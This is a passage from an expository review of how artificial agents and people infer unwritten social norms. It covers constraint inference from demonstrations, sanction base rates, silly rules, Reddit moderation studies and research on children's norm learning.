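The method also has a problem in unpredictable environments. If another shopper pushes the agent into a square that no demonstrator visited, the method treats every action there as forbidden, including those that would get the agent out.

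### Looking for what would have paid better

An observer can avoid concluding that every action it hasn't seen is forbidden by considering only the unseen actions that would have been worth taking. As in the orchard example, not taking an action is stronger evidence of a rule when people would have gained from taking it.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses this to generate artificial violations. The observer first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the world. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and predicts what would have followed. If the altered version would have earned more reward, including the reward expected afterwards, the observer treats it as a probable violation. It then trains a neural network to allow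 the demonstrations and forbid these alternatives.

If the expert does as well as the constraint allows and the observer's predictions are accurate, any alternative that earns more reward must break the constraint somewhere, since otherwise the expert would have chosen it. In practice neither condition holds exactly, so Zhang and colleagues use the extra reward only as a sign of a violation.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and real forbidden areas averaged 70.7% of the area covered by either, compared with 42.5% for an earlier method that also learned from agents that might have broken the constraint. On five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the new method's constraints committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than agents trained with the earlier method's.

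However, the maze scores don't show whether the new method solves the problem of over-caution, because Zhang and colleagues fixed the size of each method's forbidden area. To put the methods on the same scale, they treated as forbidden the 15% of each map that a method rated most dangerous. The scores therefore test only whether a method can find the right places to forbid.

A higher-reward alternative may also include a lot of permitted behaviour. For example, a shortcut across a lawn could start and finish on a public path, and an observer that marked the whole route as forbidden would wrongly forbid the path. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) therefore leave the high-reward paths unlabelled. They learn constraints from one set of examples known to be good and another that mixes good and bad,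 and report more accurate constraints than a baseline method in three simulated robot tasks.

Labelled examples of real violations would be more reliable than artificial ones, but they are hard to collect because robots usually operate within safe limits, as *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) points out. The paper's method learns from a person's corrections while the robot is working. A correction resembles a sanction because it marks particular behaviour as wrong, so an observer that uses corrections no longer depends entirely on what experts avoid.

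### Experts who want different things

Comparing demonstrations with high-reward alternatives requires knowing what each expert wants. An observer who assumes that all experts have the same goal may mistake a personal preference for a constraint. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning the preferences and the constraints together.

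Their observer starts with unlabelled paths and a fixed number of groups. It estimates how likely each path is to belong to each group, updates each group's preferences to fit its paths, and then uses greedy search to add constraints that apply to every group. It accepts a constraint only on a square that nobody has visited. In the tests, some simulated walkers liked grass and others liked rocks, but none could enter water. If a grass-lover had crossed a square of grass, that square therefore remained allowed even if the rock-lovers avoided it.

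Over 50 runs, the method identified forbidden squares with an average precision of 0.87 and an average recall of 0.96. When all walkers were treated as one group with the same tastes, the figures were 0.86 and 0.94. Separating the two kinds of walker therefore made little difference to the inferred constraints, perhaps because the paths of both kinds already covered much of the grid.

The observer still marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither kind of walker had a reason to visit them. Learning the walkers' tastes doesn't fix this, and neither does adding more walkers with the same tastes if none of them visits those squares.

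### Rules that people sometimes break

Scobee and Sastry require every demonstration to comply with the constraint, a requirement few human norms could meet. If an eleventh traveller in the three-route example takes the first route, their formula reduces the likelihood of a ban on that route from 9,500 times that of no ban to zero. If the observer instead assumes, like Cranefield and colleagues, that travellers ignore the norm 1% of the time, the ban is still about 90 times as likely as no ban after all 11 journeys.

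Another approach is to loosen the constraint itself. Anwar and colleagues distinguish hard from soft constraints by giving each action a cost and each agent a budget. A constraint is hard if the budget is zero, because the agent may then never take an action that has a cost. A larger budget makes the constraint soft, so the agent may take such actions as long as their expected total cost stays within the budget. Anwar and colleagues developed their method for hard constraints.

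A soft constraint differs from a strict norm that people sometimes break, but both can produce the same behaviour. If diners leave 5% of trays on the tables, the group may tolerate the occasional lapse or condemn every one. The observer could tell which only from how others react.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested constraint inference on demonstrations that sometimes broke the rules. In their records of a simulated running robot, 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs included a violation. Even at 80%, both their own method and an older one produced agents that almost never broke the constraint. One possible reason is that a run counted as violating the constraint after a single breach, so most of the recorded behaviour may still have been compliant.

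An observer may also want to know how far to trust an inferred constraint. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Subramanian, Liu and colleagues let the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then looks for a constraint with at least that probability of being as strict as the real one or stricter.

Uncertainty about how many people would judge a piece of driving safe can explain why an observer is cautious about unfamiliar driving. The observer keeps a probability distribution over the possible shares of people and uses a cautious estimate from the lower end. Suppose it starts with no opinion and counts each demonstration that resembles the driving as one person judging it safe. At 90% confidence, the estimate is 32% after one demonstration, 81% after ten and 98% after a hundred. At 50% confidence, it is already 71% after one. Driving that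 resembles few demonstrations therefore looks risky at first, and the observer becomes less cautious as it sees more demonstrations like it.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots. At 70% confidence, the share of runs with a violation fell below 30% during training for every robot except a pendulum, which was difficult for every method tested. For a walking robot, higher confidence reduced both violations and reward. With confidence fixed at 80%, the walking robot received more reward when the observer had 300 demonstrations rather than 100. A user who finds the behaviour too cautious can therefore collect more demonstrations instead of accepting more risk.

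This confidence covers only the uncertainty from having few demonstrations. The observer can still be wrong if it has misunderstood what the experts want, or if the experts are subject to different rules.

### A ban or a penalty?

An observer could also treat a norm as part of the reward, as a penalty for the forbidden act, and then infer it with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this approach loses anything.

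Most constraint inference involves three nested problems. The outermost is to choose a cost for each action. The next is to set a multiplier, which determines how much those costs reduce the agent's reward, and to raise it until the agent satisfies the constraint. The innermost is to train the agent with the resulting penalties. Hugessen and colleagues show that the multiplier is unnecessary if the observer can choose costs of any size, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling the multiplier. Without the multiplier, constraint inference becomes an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem in which part of the reward is already known.

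Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots. A basic version of the simpler method generally did at least as well as an established three-level method. An improved version earned significantly more reward before its first violation, and by most measures broke the constraint significantly less often. The results varied a lot between training runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train the agent, so the researchers do not claim that the simpler approach is always better.

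Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) agree that learning a correction to the reward is easier than learning a separate constraint, and prove in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it needs fewer samples. But they find that the correction may not keep an agent safe in a new environment, where a constraint would transfer better.

For example, suppose that carrying a tray to the rack takes a diner one point of effort, and the observer has learned a penalty of two points for leaving it. The observer will return its tray in this canteen, but in a larger one, where the walk takes three points, it would do better to leave the tray and accept the penalty. If it had instead learned that leaving a tray is forbidden, it would return the tray in both canteens.

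Hugessen and colleagues answer that the observer can learn the costs by the simpler method, then treat them as a constraint in the new canteen and raise the multiplier until it complies. The two papers are therefore less opposed than they appear, since an observer can learn a norm through ordinary reward inference and still apply it elsewhere as a ban. It should not carry over the size of the penalty, which depends on how strong the temptation was where it learned the norm.

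Neither form quite fits social norms. An agent with a fixed penalty will break the norm whenever it gains more than the penalty takes away, much as parents at the day-care centres seem to have treated the fine as a price for arriving late. An agent with an absolute ban on leaving trays behind would return its tray before helping someone choking at the next table. Demonstrations of ordinary meals can't show the observer which exceptions the norm allows, because none of the diners had a good enough reason to leave a tray behind.

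## When violations are rare

People's reactions to a tray left on a canteen table can show whether they have a norm against leaving one, but when people follow a norm well, there are few violations to react to. In one canteen, everyone may return their tray because others would object if they didn't, while in another everyone does so because the rack is beside the only exit. A newcomer who relies on seeing someone told off may spend weeks in either canteen without learning whether it has the norm.

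### How long the observer has to wait

Suppose one act in 1,000 breaks a norm and people punish a fifth of violations. One act in 5,000 then draws a sanction, and the chance of seeing no sanction in n acts is (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ. An observer must therefore watch about 15,000 acts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one sanction. In a canteen with 200 diners a day and one act per diner, that takes about 75 days.

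As a rule of thumb, the number of acts an observer needs is three divided by the sanction rate. If people punished every violation, 3,000 acts would be enough. But strict enforcement deters violations, and if they became five times rarer, the observer would again need 15,000.

Waiting to see a sanction might be worthwhile if sanctions reliably indicated norms. But people also punish some innocent acts, meaning acts that break no norm, and innocent acts far outnumber violations. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 acts are violations, and that people punish 20% of violations and 0.5% of innocent acts. They would then punish 20 violations and about 50 innocent acts.

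| | Acts | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 20 |
| Innocent acts | 9,900 | about 50 |

Only 20 of about 70 sanctions, or 29%, are for violations. A violation is 40 times as likely as an innocent act to draw a sanction, but most sanctions still fall on innocent acts because these outnumber violations by 99 to 1. A newcomer who took every sanction as proof of a rule would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

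The observer can do better by sorting sanctions by the type of act that preceded them. If all the violations in the table are abandoned trays, people sanction 20% of abandoned trays and 0.5% of other acts. The 50 stray sanctions look much less like evidence of a norm once the observer divides them among hundreds of types of act, such as humming or taking the last pudding.

To calculate these rates, the observer must also count the acts that drew no sanction. It has to choose its categories before it knows the rules. If the norm covers only trays with food on them, a category for all trays will make the sanction rate too low, while a separate category for each dish will contain too few acts to estimate a rate reliably.

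Chance sanctions can mislead the observer when categories are small. Suppose it sees ten acts of each type, and people punish at the same rates as before. An innocent type of act has a 5% chance of drawing at least one sanction, so about 50 of 1,000 innocent types would look suspicious. If the observer waits for a second sanction before suspecting a norm, only about one innocent type in 1,000 will mislead it, but it will miss 38% of the forbidden types. Sorting also fails if the stray sanctions are concentrated on one type of act, as they were in the public goods games where players punished generous contributors.

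### Why accuracy is a misleading score

The same imbalance affects a classifier that learns to predict disapproval. If it labelled every act in the table as innocent, it would be right 99% of the time without learning anything about the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this in training by giving punished and unpunished examples equal total weight.

For the same reason, researchers often score classifiers by balanced accuracy:

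balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of violations flagged + share of innocent acts passed)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations a classifier flags and the share of innocent acts it passes. A classifier that never flags anything scores 50%, no better than tossing a coin. One that flags 80% of violations and passes 95% of innocent acts scores 87.5%, even though its ordinary accuracy, 94.9%, is lower than the first classifier's.

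However, a high balanced accuracy doesn't mean an agent should obey every warning. The second classifier would flag 80 violations and 495 innocent acts, so 86% of its warnings would be false. Balanced accuracy measures how well a classifier separates the two types of act, but an agent deciding what to avoid also needs to know how common each type is.

### Rules that make enforcement visible

A newcomer has more chances to see enforcement in a group with more rules. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that this is one benefit of silly rules, which bring nobody material gain however much a group cares about them.

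Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of arrow-making among the Awá people of Brazil. Awá men keep their arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers, although neither practice seems to make the arrows work better. An observer that looked for the purpose of each step might leave these practices out. But one man makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this mockery better evidence of a norm than the lack of any practical purpose.

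They tested the value of silly rules in simulated groups of 100 agents. The agents meet in pairs, one as the victim and the other as a bystander, and an outsider may break a rule against the victim. Some agents always punish violations when they are bystanders, and they signal this at each meeting, which slightly lowers their score. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and otherwise breaks the rule. If the rule is important, the victim gains a point from compliance and loses a point from a violation. If it is silly, the victim's score doesn't change either way.

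The agents know all the rules but not how many of the others are punishers. They can leave the group for good, and are better off leaving if fewer than half of its members are punishers. Silly rules add meetings without reducing the number of important ones. When 90% of meetings concern silly rules, there are ten meetings for every important one, so an agent can learn a lot about the others at little risk.

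The researchers ran 1,000 groups for each combination of settings, in three situations:

- **Agents rightly confident that 60% are punishers.** They had little left to learn, so silly rules only added signalling costs. Groups with more silly rules shrank and collapsed more often.
- **Agents unsure, with 60% still punishers.** Their initial estimate was also 60%, but it had so little weight that one bystander who didn't punish would lower it to 40%. When signalling was cheap, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly meetings were still going after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members.
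- **Agents unsure, with only 40% punishers.** Groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for their members, because staying cost them more than leaving.

These agents already know the rules and see signals of willingness to punish violations. They never see an actual punishment, because outsiders break rules only when the bystander won't punish them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that silly rules help members judge how reliably a group enforces its rules, but it doesn't test whether silly rules help a newcomer learn what the group's rules are.

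Objections to violations of one rule might still indirectly help a newcomer learn about another. Suppose a newcomer has seen diners object to one in five people who wear hats at the table. It could assume that they would also object to about one in five abandoned trays, which would help it interpret the few abandoned trays it sees. This would work only if diners care about both rules about equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against treating every enforced rule as equally important, because an agent that can't follow them all should give up the silly ones first.

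### The harmless berry

In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied agents that do have to learn what to avoid. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, gather berries worth four points each. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, each further berry it eats is worth only one point. The delay makes it very hard for the agent to work out which berry was responsible.

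The researchers compared three versions of this world. The first has no rules. In the second, pink berries are taboo, and an agent that eats one changes colour. The other agents can see the change, but the eater can't. In the third, a harmless green berry is also taboo, and eating it causes the same colour change.

Agents can punish one another with a beam, which takes 35 points from the target and normally 20 from the punisher. If the target has broken a taboo, the punisher gains 15 points instead. Each such punishment still lowers the group's total by 20 points, so a silly rule is worth having only if it prevents enough poisoning to make up for the extra punishments.

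Agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with the pink taboo. With both taboos, they learned faster and spent less time poisoned. Late in training, agents with two taboos even ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one. Over the course of training, agents first stopped punishing the innocent, then became better at punishing offenders, and only then learned to avoid taboo berries.

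Köster and colleagues think the harmless taboo helps because it gives agents more practice at enforcement. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate. As agents improve, punishment follows violations more quickly and reliably, so offenders can more easily learn what they did wrong. Among the 15 populations with only the pink taboo, those with more punishment early in training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker (−0.5) among the 15 populations with both taboos, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

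The groups' total earnings improved less clearly. They were higher with the silly rule only in the middle of training, and the difference was significant in two of ten periods after correction for multiple comparisons. By the end, the extra rule's drawbacks had apparently cancelled out its benefits.

The silly rule also helped early in training, when violations were common because untrained agents eat whatever they find. Once agents comply with both taboos, sanctions are rare, and a newcomer that only watches has little to learn from. In human groups, silly rules may keep producing violations because newcomers can't guess them. To test language models, Wynn and colleagues relied on this and built 48 silly norms, such as one requiring messages of more than 400 words.

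### A real record of sanctions

The discussion site Reddit has a large record of real sanctions. Volunteer moderators in its communities, called subreddits, remove comments they consider unacceptable. About half of all subreddits have no written rules. In *The Internet’s Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) tried to infer the norms behind the removals.

They saved comments as people posted them, then checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed. Over ten months they collected about 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded more than a million replies to other removed comments, because moderators often delete a whole exchange when only the first comment is at fault. They also left out small and non-English subreddits, which left 2.8 million removals from 100 subreddits. They then looked for norms in four steps:

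1. Train a separate classifier on each subreddit, using equal numbers of removed and surviving comments.
2. Ask every classifier whether its own subreddit would remove each of the 2.8 million comments.
3. Group together subreddits whose classifiers tend to agree.
4. Sort the comments that each group would remove into topics, and have three people read examples from each topic and name the norm.

The analysis identified 8 "macro" norms shared by nearly all the subreddits, 21 "meso" norms shared by groups of subreddits, and 15 "micro" norms specific to single subreddits. The macro norms include bans on personal attacks, racist or homophobic abuse, and criticism of moderators. Some meso norms would surprise a newcomer, such as the one against comments that only say thank you. The science forum r/askscience has a micro norm against high-school science theories.

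The macro norms have the best support, because at least 96 of the 100 classifiers had to predict that their subreddits would remove a comment. A micro norm depends mainly on one classifier's predictions differing from the rest, and the classifiers were not very accurate. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged 71.4%, but a classifier that flagged everything would score 66.7% on balanced data. Some of the odder micro norms, such as one against lacking confidence in one's own position, might reflect a classifier's errors. The readers also couldn't identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics.

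Tests on balanced data overstate how precise such classifiers would be in practice. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that moderators typically remove only about 5% of comments. At that rate, a classifier with 71.4% precision and recall on balanced data would have a precision of about 12%.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues also point out that their method can't find "passive norms", which nobody has thought of breaking. A subreddit might strongly object to people giving away the ending of a television series, but if nobody has ever done so there, moderators have had nothing to remove.

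### What the moderators miss

Moderators also leave many violations up. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated how often comments on 97 of these subreddits break the macro norms. They used classifiers to pick out suspicious comments and had people check a sample. Of the comments that moderators had left up, 6.25% broke a macro norm in 2016–17 and 4.28% did in late 2020. Moderators had removed only 4.9% of violations in the first period and 10.5% in the second.

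Some of the surviving comments in the 2016–17 data are therefore violations. If one in 16 is, a classifier trained on them as examples of acceptable behaviour will learn to accept some violations. The removal rate also varied greatly between norms. The table shows the 2016–17 rates and the likelihood ratio for a violation that stays up, which is one minus the removal rate.

| Type of violation | Share removed | Ratio for a violation left up |
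|---|---|---|
| Links to pornography | 34.5% | 0.65 |
| Abuse or criticism of moderators | 26.2% | 0.74 |
| Calling someone too sensitive | 12.9% | 0.87 |
| Inflammatory political claims | 4.3% | 0.96 |
| Misogynistic or vulgar slurs | 4.1% | 0.96 |

An observer that assumed the same removal rate for every norm would underestimate how many slurs people post, and might conclude that subreddits tolerate them. Moderators were eight times as likely to remove a pornographic link, but that doesn't mean they disapprove of it eight times as much. Park and colleagues suggest that automatic filters may recognise such links more easily, and that moderators may fear Reddit's reaction if the links stay up.

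Some of the surviving violations may not break the norms of the subreddit where they were posted. Park and colleagues applied the macro norms everywhere, although some communities accept vulgar or inflammatory comments. Leaving out political and adult subreddits lowered the rate for 2016–17 only to 5.26%, so local tolerance probably doesn't explain most of the surviving violations. But the observer can't tell whether moderators tolerated a particular comment or never saw it.

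Moderators also remove comments by mistake. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million decisions from the public logs of 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial. About one decision in seven belonged to a case where moderators had disagreed, and nearly half of those decisions were in cases involving a bot. In 93% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a human, the bot removed a comment and a human immediately restored it. An observer that treated the first response as the group's verdict would learn the bot's word filter as well as the norms. Chandrasekharan and colleagues used a 24-hour delay, which avoids the errors that humans correct within a day.

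Comment removals also undercount enforcement because they exclude bans and removed posts. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), a study of 50,690 subreddits, therefore uses them as a lower bound.

Even accurate records can lead a classifier to the wrong rule. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues trained models on the same removals and tested them on 50 invented comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticising anyone. Of 60 models, 16 flagged all 50 comments. These models had apparently learned a rule against mentioning moderators, when the norm may only forbid abusing them. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that included the word, so they may object to any mention. But the dataset contained equal numbers of removed and kept comments, which inflates the removal rate. If moderators normally remove 5% of comments, a rate of 90% in the balanced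 data corresponds to only about 32% in ordinary conversation.

### Pooling and remembering cases

Observers can shorten the wait by sharing what they see, as agents in the cleaning game did. A hundred newcomers who each watch 150 acts will together watch the 15,000 needed for a good chance of seeing one sanction. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) provides a public record of over two million removed comments that newcomers could share. More than 40,000 of these comments are labeled with the macro norm they broke. Newcomers could use the labels to sort sanctions by type, although the labels were assigned automatically and some may be wrong.

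Pooling records from different groups works only for norms that the groups share. When Kim, Beniwal and colleagues trained a separate model on each subreddit's removals, the models had an average F1 score of 0.81. When they trained the same type of model on pooled removals from 60 subreddits, without telling it where each comment came from, the score fell to 0.73. A newcomer to a subreddit could learn about insults from the pooled record, but would need local cases to learn that people there shouldn't say thank you.

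Savarimuthu's agents dropped a norm when sanctions stopped. An observer can also avoid this by keeping old cases, but if it never discards any, it will keep following rules that the group has abandoned, as the frozen classifier does. For example, moderators often removed comments about Donald Trump from subreddits in 2016, but a newcomer today shouldn't assume that they still do.

A sensible compromise is to give up a norm only after seeing violations go unpunished. At the rates in the first table, one punished violation multiplies the odds that a norm exists by 40, and it takes 17 unpunished violations to cancel that increase. The absence of sanctions in a month without violations shouldn't lower the odds. If the norm has lapsed and people are tempted to break it, the 17 violations should appear fairly soon.

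### Asking, or breaking the rule on purpose

A newcomer can learn as much from one honest answer as from months of watching. Suppose a diner who is asked about trays would say there is a rule 90% of the time if there is one, and 10% of the time if there isn't. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that there is a rule by nine, and a second independent "yes" brings the total factor to 81. Asking can even uncover a passive norm, if the newcomer thinks of the right question.

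But official answers may leave out much of what a group enforces. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues found that ChatGPT predicted removals no better with a subreddit's written rules than with only the subreddit's name. The rules did help in some communities. In one about fantasy football, they raised ChatGPT's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.48, but a model trained on that community's removals reached 0.82. Moderators also seldom explain individual decisions. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, only about 16% of the comments came with an interpretable reason.

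Members may also be unable to put their standards into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that learned directly from people's judgements of texts with models that could use only explicit criteria. Explicit criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in fields such as law and journalism, but 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Algorithms found these criteria, so the figures don't show how much a member could explain if asked. They do suggest that a list of rules, however long, might leave out some of a group's standards.

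If nobody can or will answer, the newcomer could break the suspected rule on purpose, as Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest, instead of waiting for somebody else to break it. If people punish a fifth of violations, 14 deliberate violations give a 95% chance of at least one sanction. The newcomer would have to watch 15,000 ordinary acts for the same chance. If all 14 violations go unpunished, the odds that the norm exists fall by a factor of about 23.

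The consequences of breaking a rule to test it depend on the rule. In the berry world, one punishment takes away as many points as an agent earns from almost nine healthy berries. In a canteen, 14 abandoned trays would annoy the cleaners and could give the newcomer a bad reputation. Diners might also make allowances for a stranger, so the newcomer would underestimate how strictly they treat one another. Other newcomers who saw the trays might conclude that leaving them is normal. An agent could reasonably wear a hat to lunch to see whether anyone objects, but it shouldn't push someone to find out whether the group forbids pushing.

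## Mistaking common practice for obligation

A newcomer who doesn't want to break rules on purpose, and can't wait months for someone else to break them, may assume that whatever nearly everyone does is compulsory. In a canteen where everyone returns their trays, this means only a short walk for the newcomer. The mistake does more harm if the newcomer scolds people for not following a harmless habit, or follows it when there is a good reason not to. Artificial observers often make this mistake. The newcomer in the orchard acquired roughly nine false norms, and constraint inference tends to classify whatever experts happened not to do as forbidden. People also make the mistake, from early childhood.

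### Other reasons for acting alike

Suppose that 95% of diners return their trays. A norm would explain this, but so would several other things:

- Shared taste: the diners all dislike mess.
- Convenience: the rack stands beside the only exit.
- A physical limit: the exit gate opens only when a tray slides into the rack.
- Imitation: each diner copies whoever left before.
- A convention that nobody enforces: the diners have settled on one way of clearing up because it helps to do the same as everyone else.

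*Engineering the emergence of norms* (Haynes, Luck and colleagues, 2017) describes a convention as a stable pattern of behaviour that imposes no obligation. Someone who departs from it suffers only the natural consequences. A diner who stacks a tray the wrong way round may find that it doesn't fit, but nobody will complain. Haynes and colleagues add that a convention can become a norm if the group values conformity and starts punishing people who don't conform. Diners would stack their trays the same way before and after that change.

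If all these explanations predict that 95% of diners will return their trays, a thousand more returned trays will not help the observer choose between them.

Li and colleagues defined NormGym's norms to exclude physical limits and the agent's own task, and made the norms arbitrary so that a language model would be less likely to succeed by recalling familiar manners. In a real canteen, the patterns a newcomer sees may come from physical limits or people's own tasks rather than from norms.

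### Rules that most people break

The reverse mistake is to conclude that no rule exists because most people ignore it. On some roads, most drivers exceed the speed limit whenever traffic allows. Drivers don't have to infer the speed limit because it is written law, but unwritten norms can be just as widely broken.

Haynes and colleagues suggest that drivers who keep to the limit may do so as much from social pressure as from fear of getting caught, while persistent speeders may feel no such pressure. In that case, only some drivers hold the norm. Law and norm can also conflict. In an example from the same review, army officers once considered it an obligation to duel in defence of their honour, and many did so although the law forbade it. Someone who watches fast traffic might conclude that the real rule is to keep up with everyone else, and in some places that might be right.

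An observer can still find evidence for a norm when violations are frequent, as long as the observer expects them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of drivers would exceed 50 km/h on a road if nobody minded, and that 80% do so where there is a norm against it. The observer sees eight of ten drivers speeding. Each speeder has a likelihood ratio (norm to no norm) of 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, and each of the other two has one of 0.2/0.05, or 4. Together, the ten drivers favour the norm by about 4 to 1.

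An observer that assumed 90% of drivers obey any norm would reach the opposite conclusion, because the same ten drivers would then count against the norm by about 200,000 to 1.

The calculation depends heavily on the temptation rate of 95%, which a newcomer usually can't measure. Drivers also tend to match the speed of the car in front, so ten cars in a line are not ten independent observations.

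### Agents that wait to hear a demand

An agent could avoid treating every habit as a rule by requiring some sign that people demand the behaviour. In *Normal = Normative?*, Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues (2009) designed agents this way. Most earlier simulations had treated conformity as thoughtless imitation. Campennì and colleagues instead defined a norm as a behaviour that spreads because the corresponding commands and beliefs spread too, so their agents needed to represent norms separately from what people do.

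One could easily summarise these agents as following whatever enough others do, but that leaves out half of the rule. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, describe how the agents' norm-recognition module works:

1. The agent notes each thing it sees or hears, along with who did or said it and what form it took. It might be an act, a plain statement, a request, a command or a judgement of right and wrong.
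2. A command or a judgement creates a candidate norm. "You must answer when asked" would do so, but "When asked, Paul answers" would not.
3. The agent then looks out for behaviour and further messages that match the candidate.
4. If the share of people who comply passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a belief that the norm exists. If nothing more turns up within a fixed time, the agent forgets the candidate.

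Neither demands nor compliance alone is enough for an agent to infer a rule. An agent that sees everyone wearing a coat in winter won't infer a dress code unless somebody tells people to wear coats.

In *Minding Norms (Hunting for Norms)*, Bradford rebuilt a later version of the simulation, which has two types of agent, social conformers and norm detectors. Conformers have no memory and copy the most common action in their current setting. A norm detector also copies the majority until it has a norm. It adopts an action as a norm if enough agents perform it and the detector has received strong enough messages about it. It then keeps to that norm whatever the others do.

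In Bradford's version, each norm detector has its own compliance threshold, which is somewhere between 0 and 70%. It also keeps a score for the messages about each action:

new score = old score² + strength of the latest message

The score must exceed 1, and it falls at every step, by 0.2 for an agent with a memory of five steps. Two messages in a row with a strength of 0.9 would take the score from zero to 1.39, which is enough. A message with a strength of 0.3 at every step would never take it above about 0.31, so a casual remark can't create a norm, however often the agent hears it.

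The agents move among four settings, each with two actions of its own and one that is available in all four. Norm detectors converge on one action better than conformers do, because conformers change their behaviour to suit each new group. When Campennì and colleagues added a barrier that suddenly stopped agents from moving between settings, new norms arose more easily. Norm detectors could form these norms regardless of which actions were most frequent, so the actions they regarded as normative no longer matched the most common ones.

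Bradford doubts that the first result is general, because it seems to depend on the action available in every setting. The original paper gives queueing as an example of such an action, but people queue to do something else, such as buy lunch. Bradford points out that if every agent chose to queue in every setting, the settings would no longer differ. The agents may have converged on that action partly because it was the only one they could take everywhere, which is closer to a physical limit than to a norm.

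The messages in Bradford's version are also poor evidence of a demand. Each agent sends messages about its own current action, with a strength drawn at random, so when a norm detector receives two strong messages, they may indicate only that two agents did the same thing.

Even with better messages, requiring both signals leads to mistakes. If 30% of diners return their trays and everyone condemns the rest, an agent with a compliance threshold of 50% will never recognise the norm. If most diners return their trays only because the rack is beside the exit, and one fussy diner announces that people must do so, the agent will infer a norm that only that diner holds. The threshold screens out demands that nobody follows, but it doesn't test why people comply.

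### From "is" to "ought" in children

Even infants seem to expect approval to depend on conformity. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured 11-month-olds' pupils, which widen in surprise. The infants showed surprise when others disapproved of and excluded someone who had behaved like everyone else, and when others approved of someone who had behaved differently. This shows how infants expect others to treat a nonconformist, but not that they consider nonconformity wrong.

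By the age of three, children object to nonconformity themselves. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler and colleagues had three-year-olds watch an adult perform an action, with no sign that it was the proper thing to do. When somebody else later acted differently, the children protested. The researchers called three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists". In the canteen, a learner who did the same would see one diner return a tray and object when the next diner didn't.

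Children also treat a group's habits as rules for its members. For *So It Is, So It Shall Be* (2017), Roberts, Gelman and Ho invented two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, with different harmless habits, such as eating different kinds of berry. They described a Hibble who ate the kind of berry that Glerks eat, and asked children aged 4 to 13 and adults to judge it. Children disapproved of such individuals, although nobody had said that Hibbles ought to eat one kind of berry. The disapproval weakened with age. It appeared whether the groups were competing or cooperating, so rivalry doesn't explain it.

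Still, young children can tell a norm from a preference if someone tells them which is which. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. Each child picked out some items, then heard an adult or another child endorse different ones, either as what people conventionally use or as a personal preference. Children gave up their own choice more often when they heard about a convention, even if the speaker was another child. An adult who acts silently doesn't tell children whether the action is a norm or a preference, and the children in the study by Schmidt and colleagues seem to have inferred a norm on their own.

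What a group does may even influence a learner more than how it reacts. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* found, as its title indicates, that the group's actions guided children more when the two conflicted. A newcomer who learned the same way would copy diners who leave their trays, even if those diners grumbled about it.

### What adults treat as normal

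Adults are less inclined than children to condemn a Hibble for the berries it eats, but how common an act is still affects their moral judgements. In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic in the Stability and Change of Moral Norms* (2018), Lindström, Jangard and colleagues ran nine experiments in which they varied how many people behaved selfishly or altruistically. Participants judged both kinds of behaviour as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when common than when rare. The effect on selfish behaviour is particularly informative because participants presumably already had a firm view of selfishness.

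The word "normal" mixes what people usually do with what they should do. In *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017), Bear and Knobe asked some people for the average amount of things such as daily hours of television, others for the ideal amount, and others for the normal amount. The normal amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. A newcomer who asks "Is it normal to return your tray here?" may therefore get an answer that combines whether diners usually do it with whether they should. The newcomer would learn more by asking those two questions separately.

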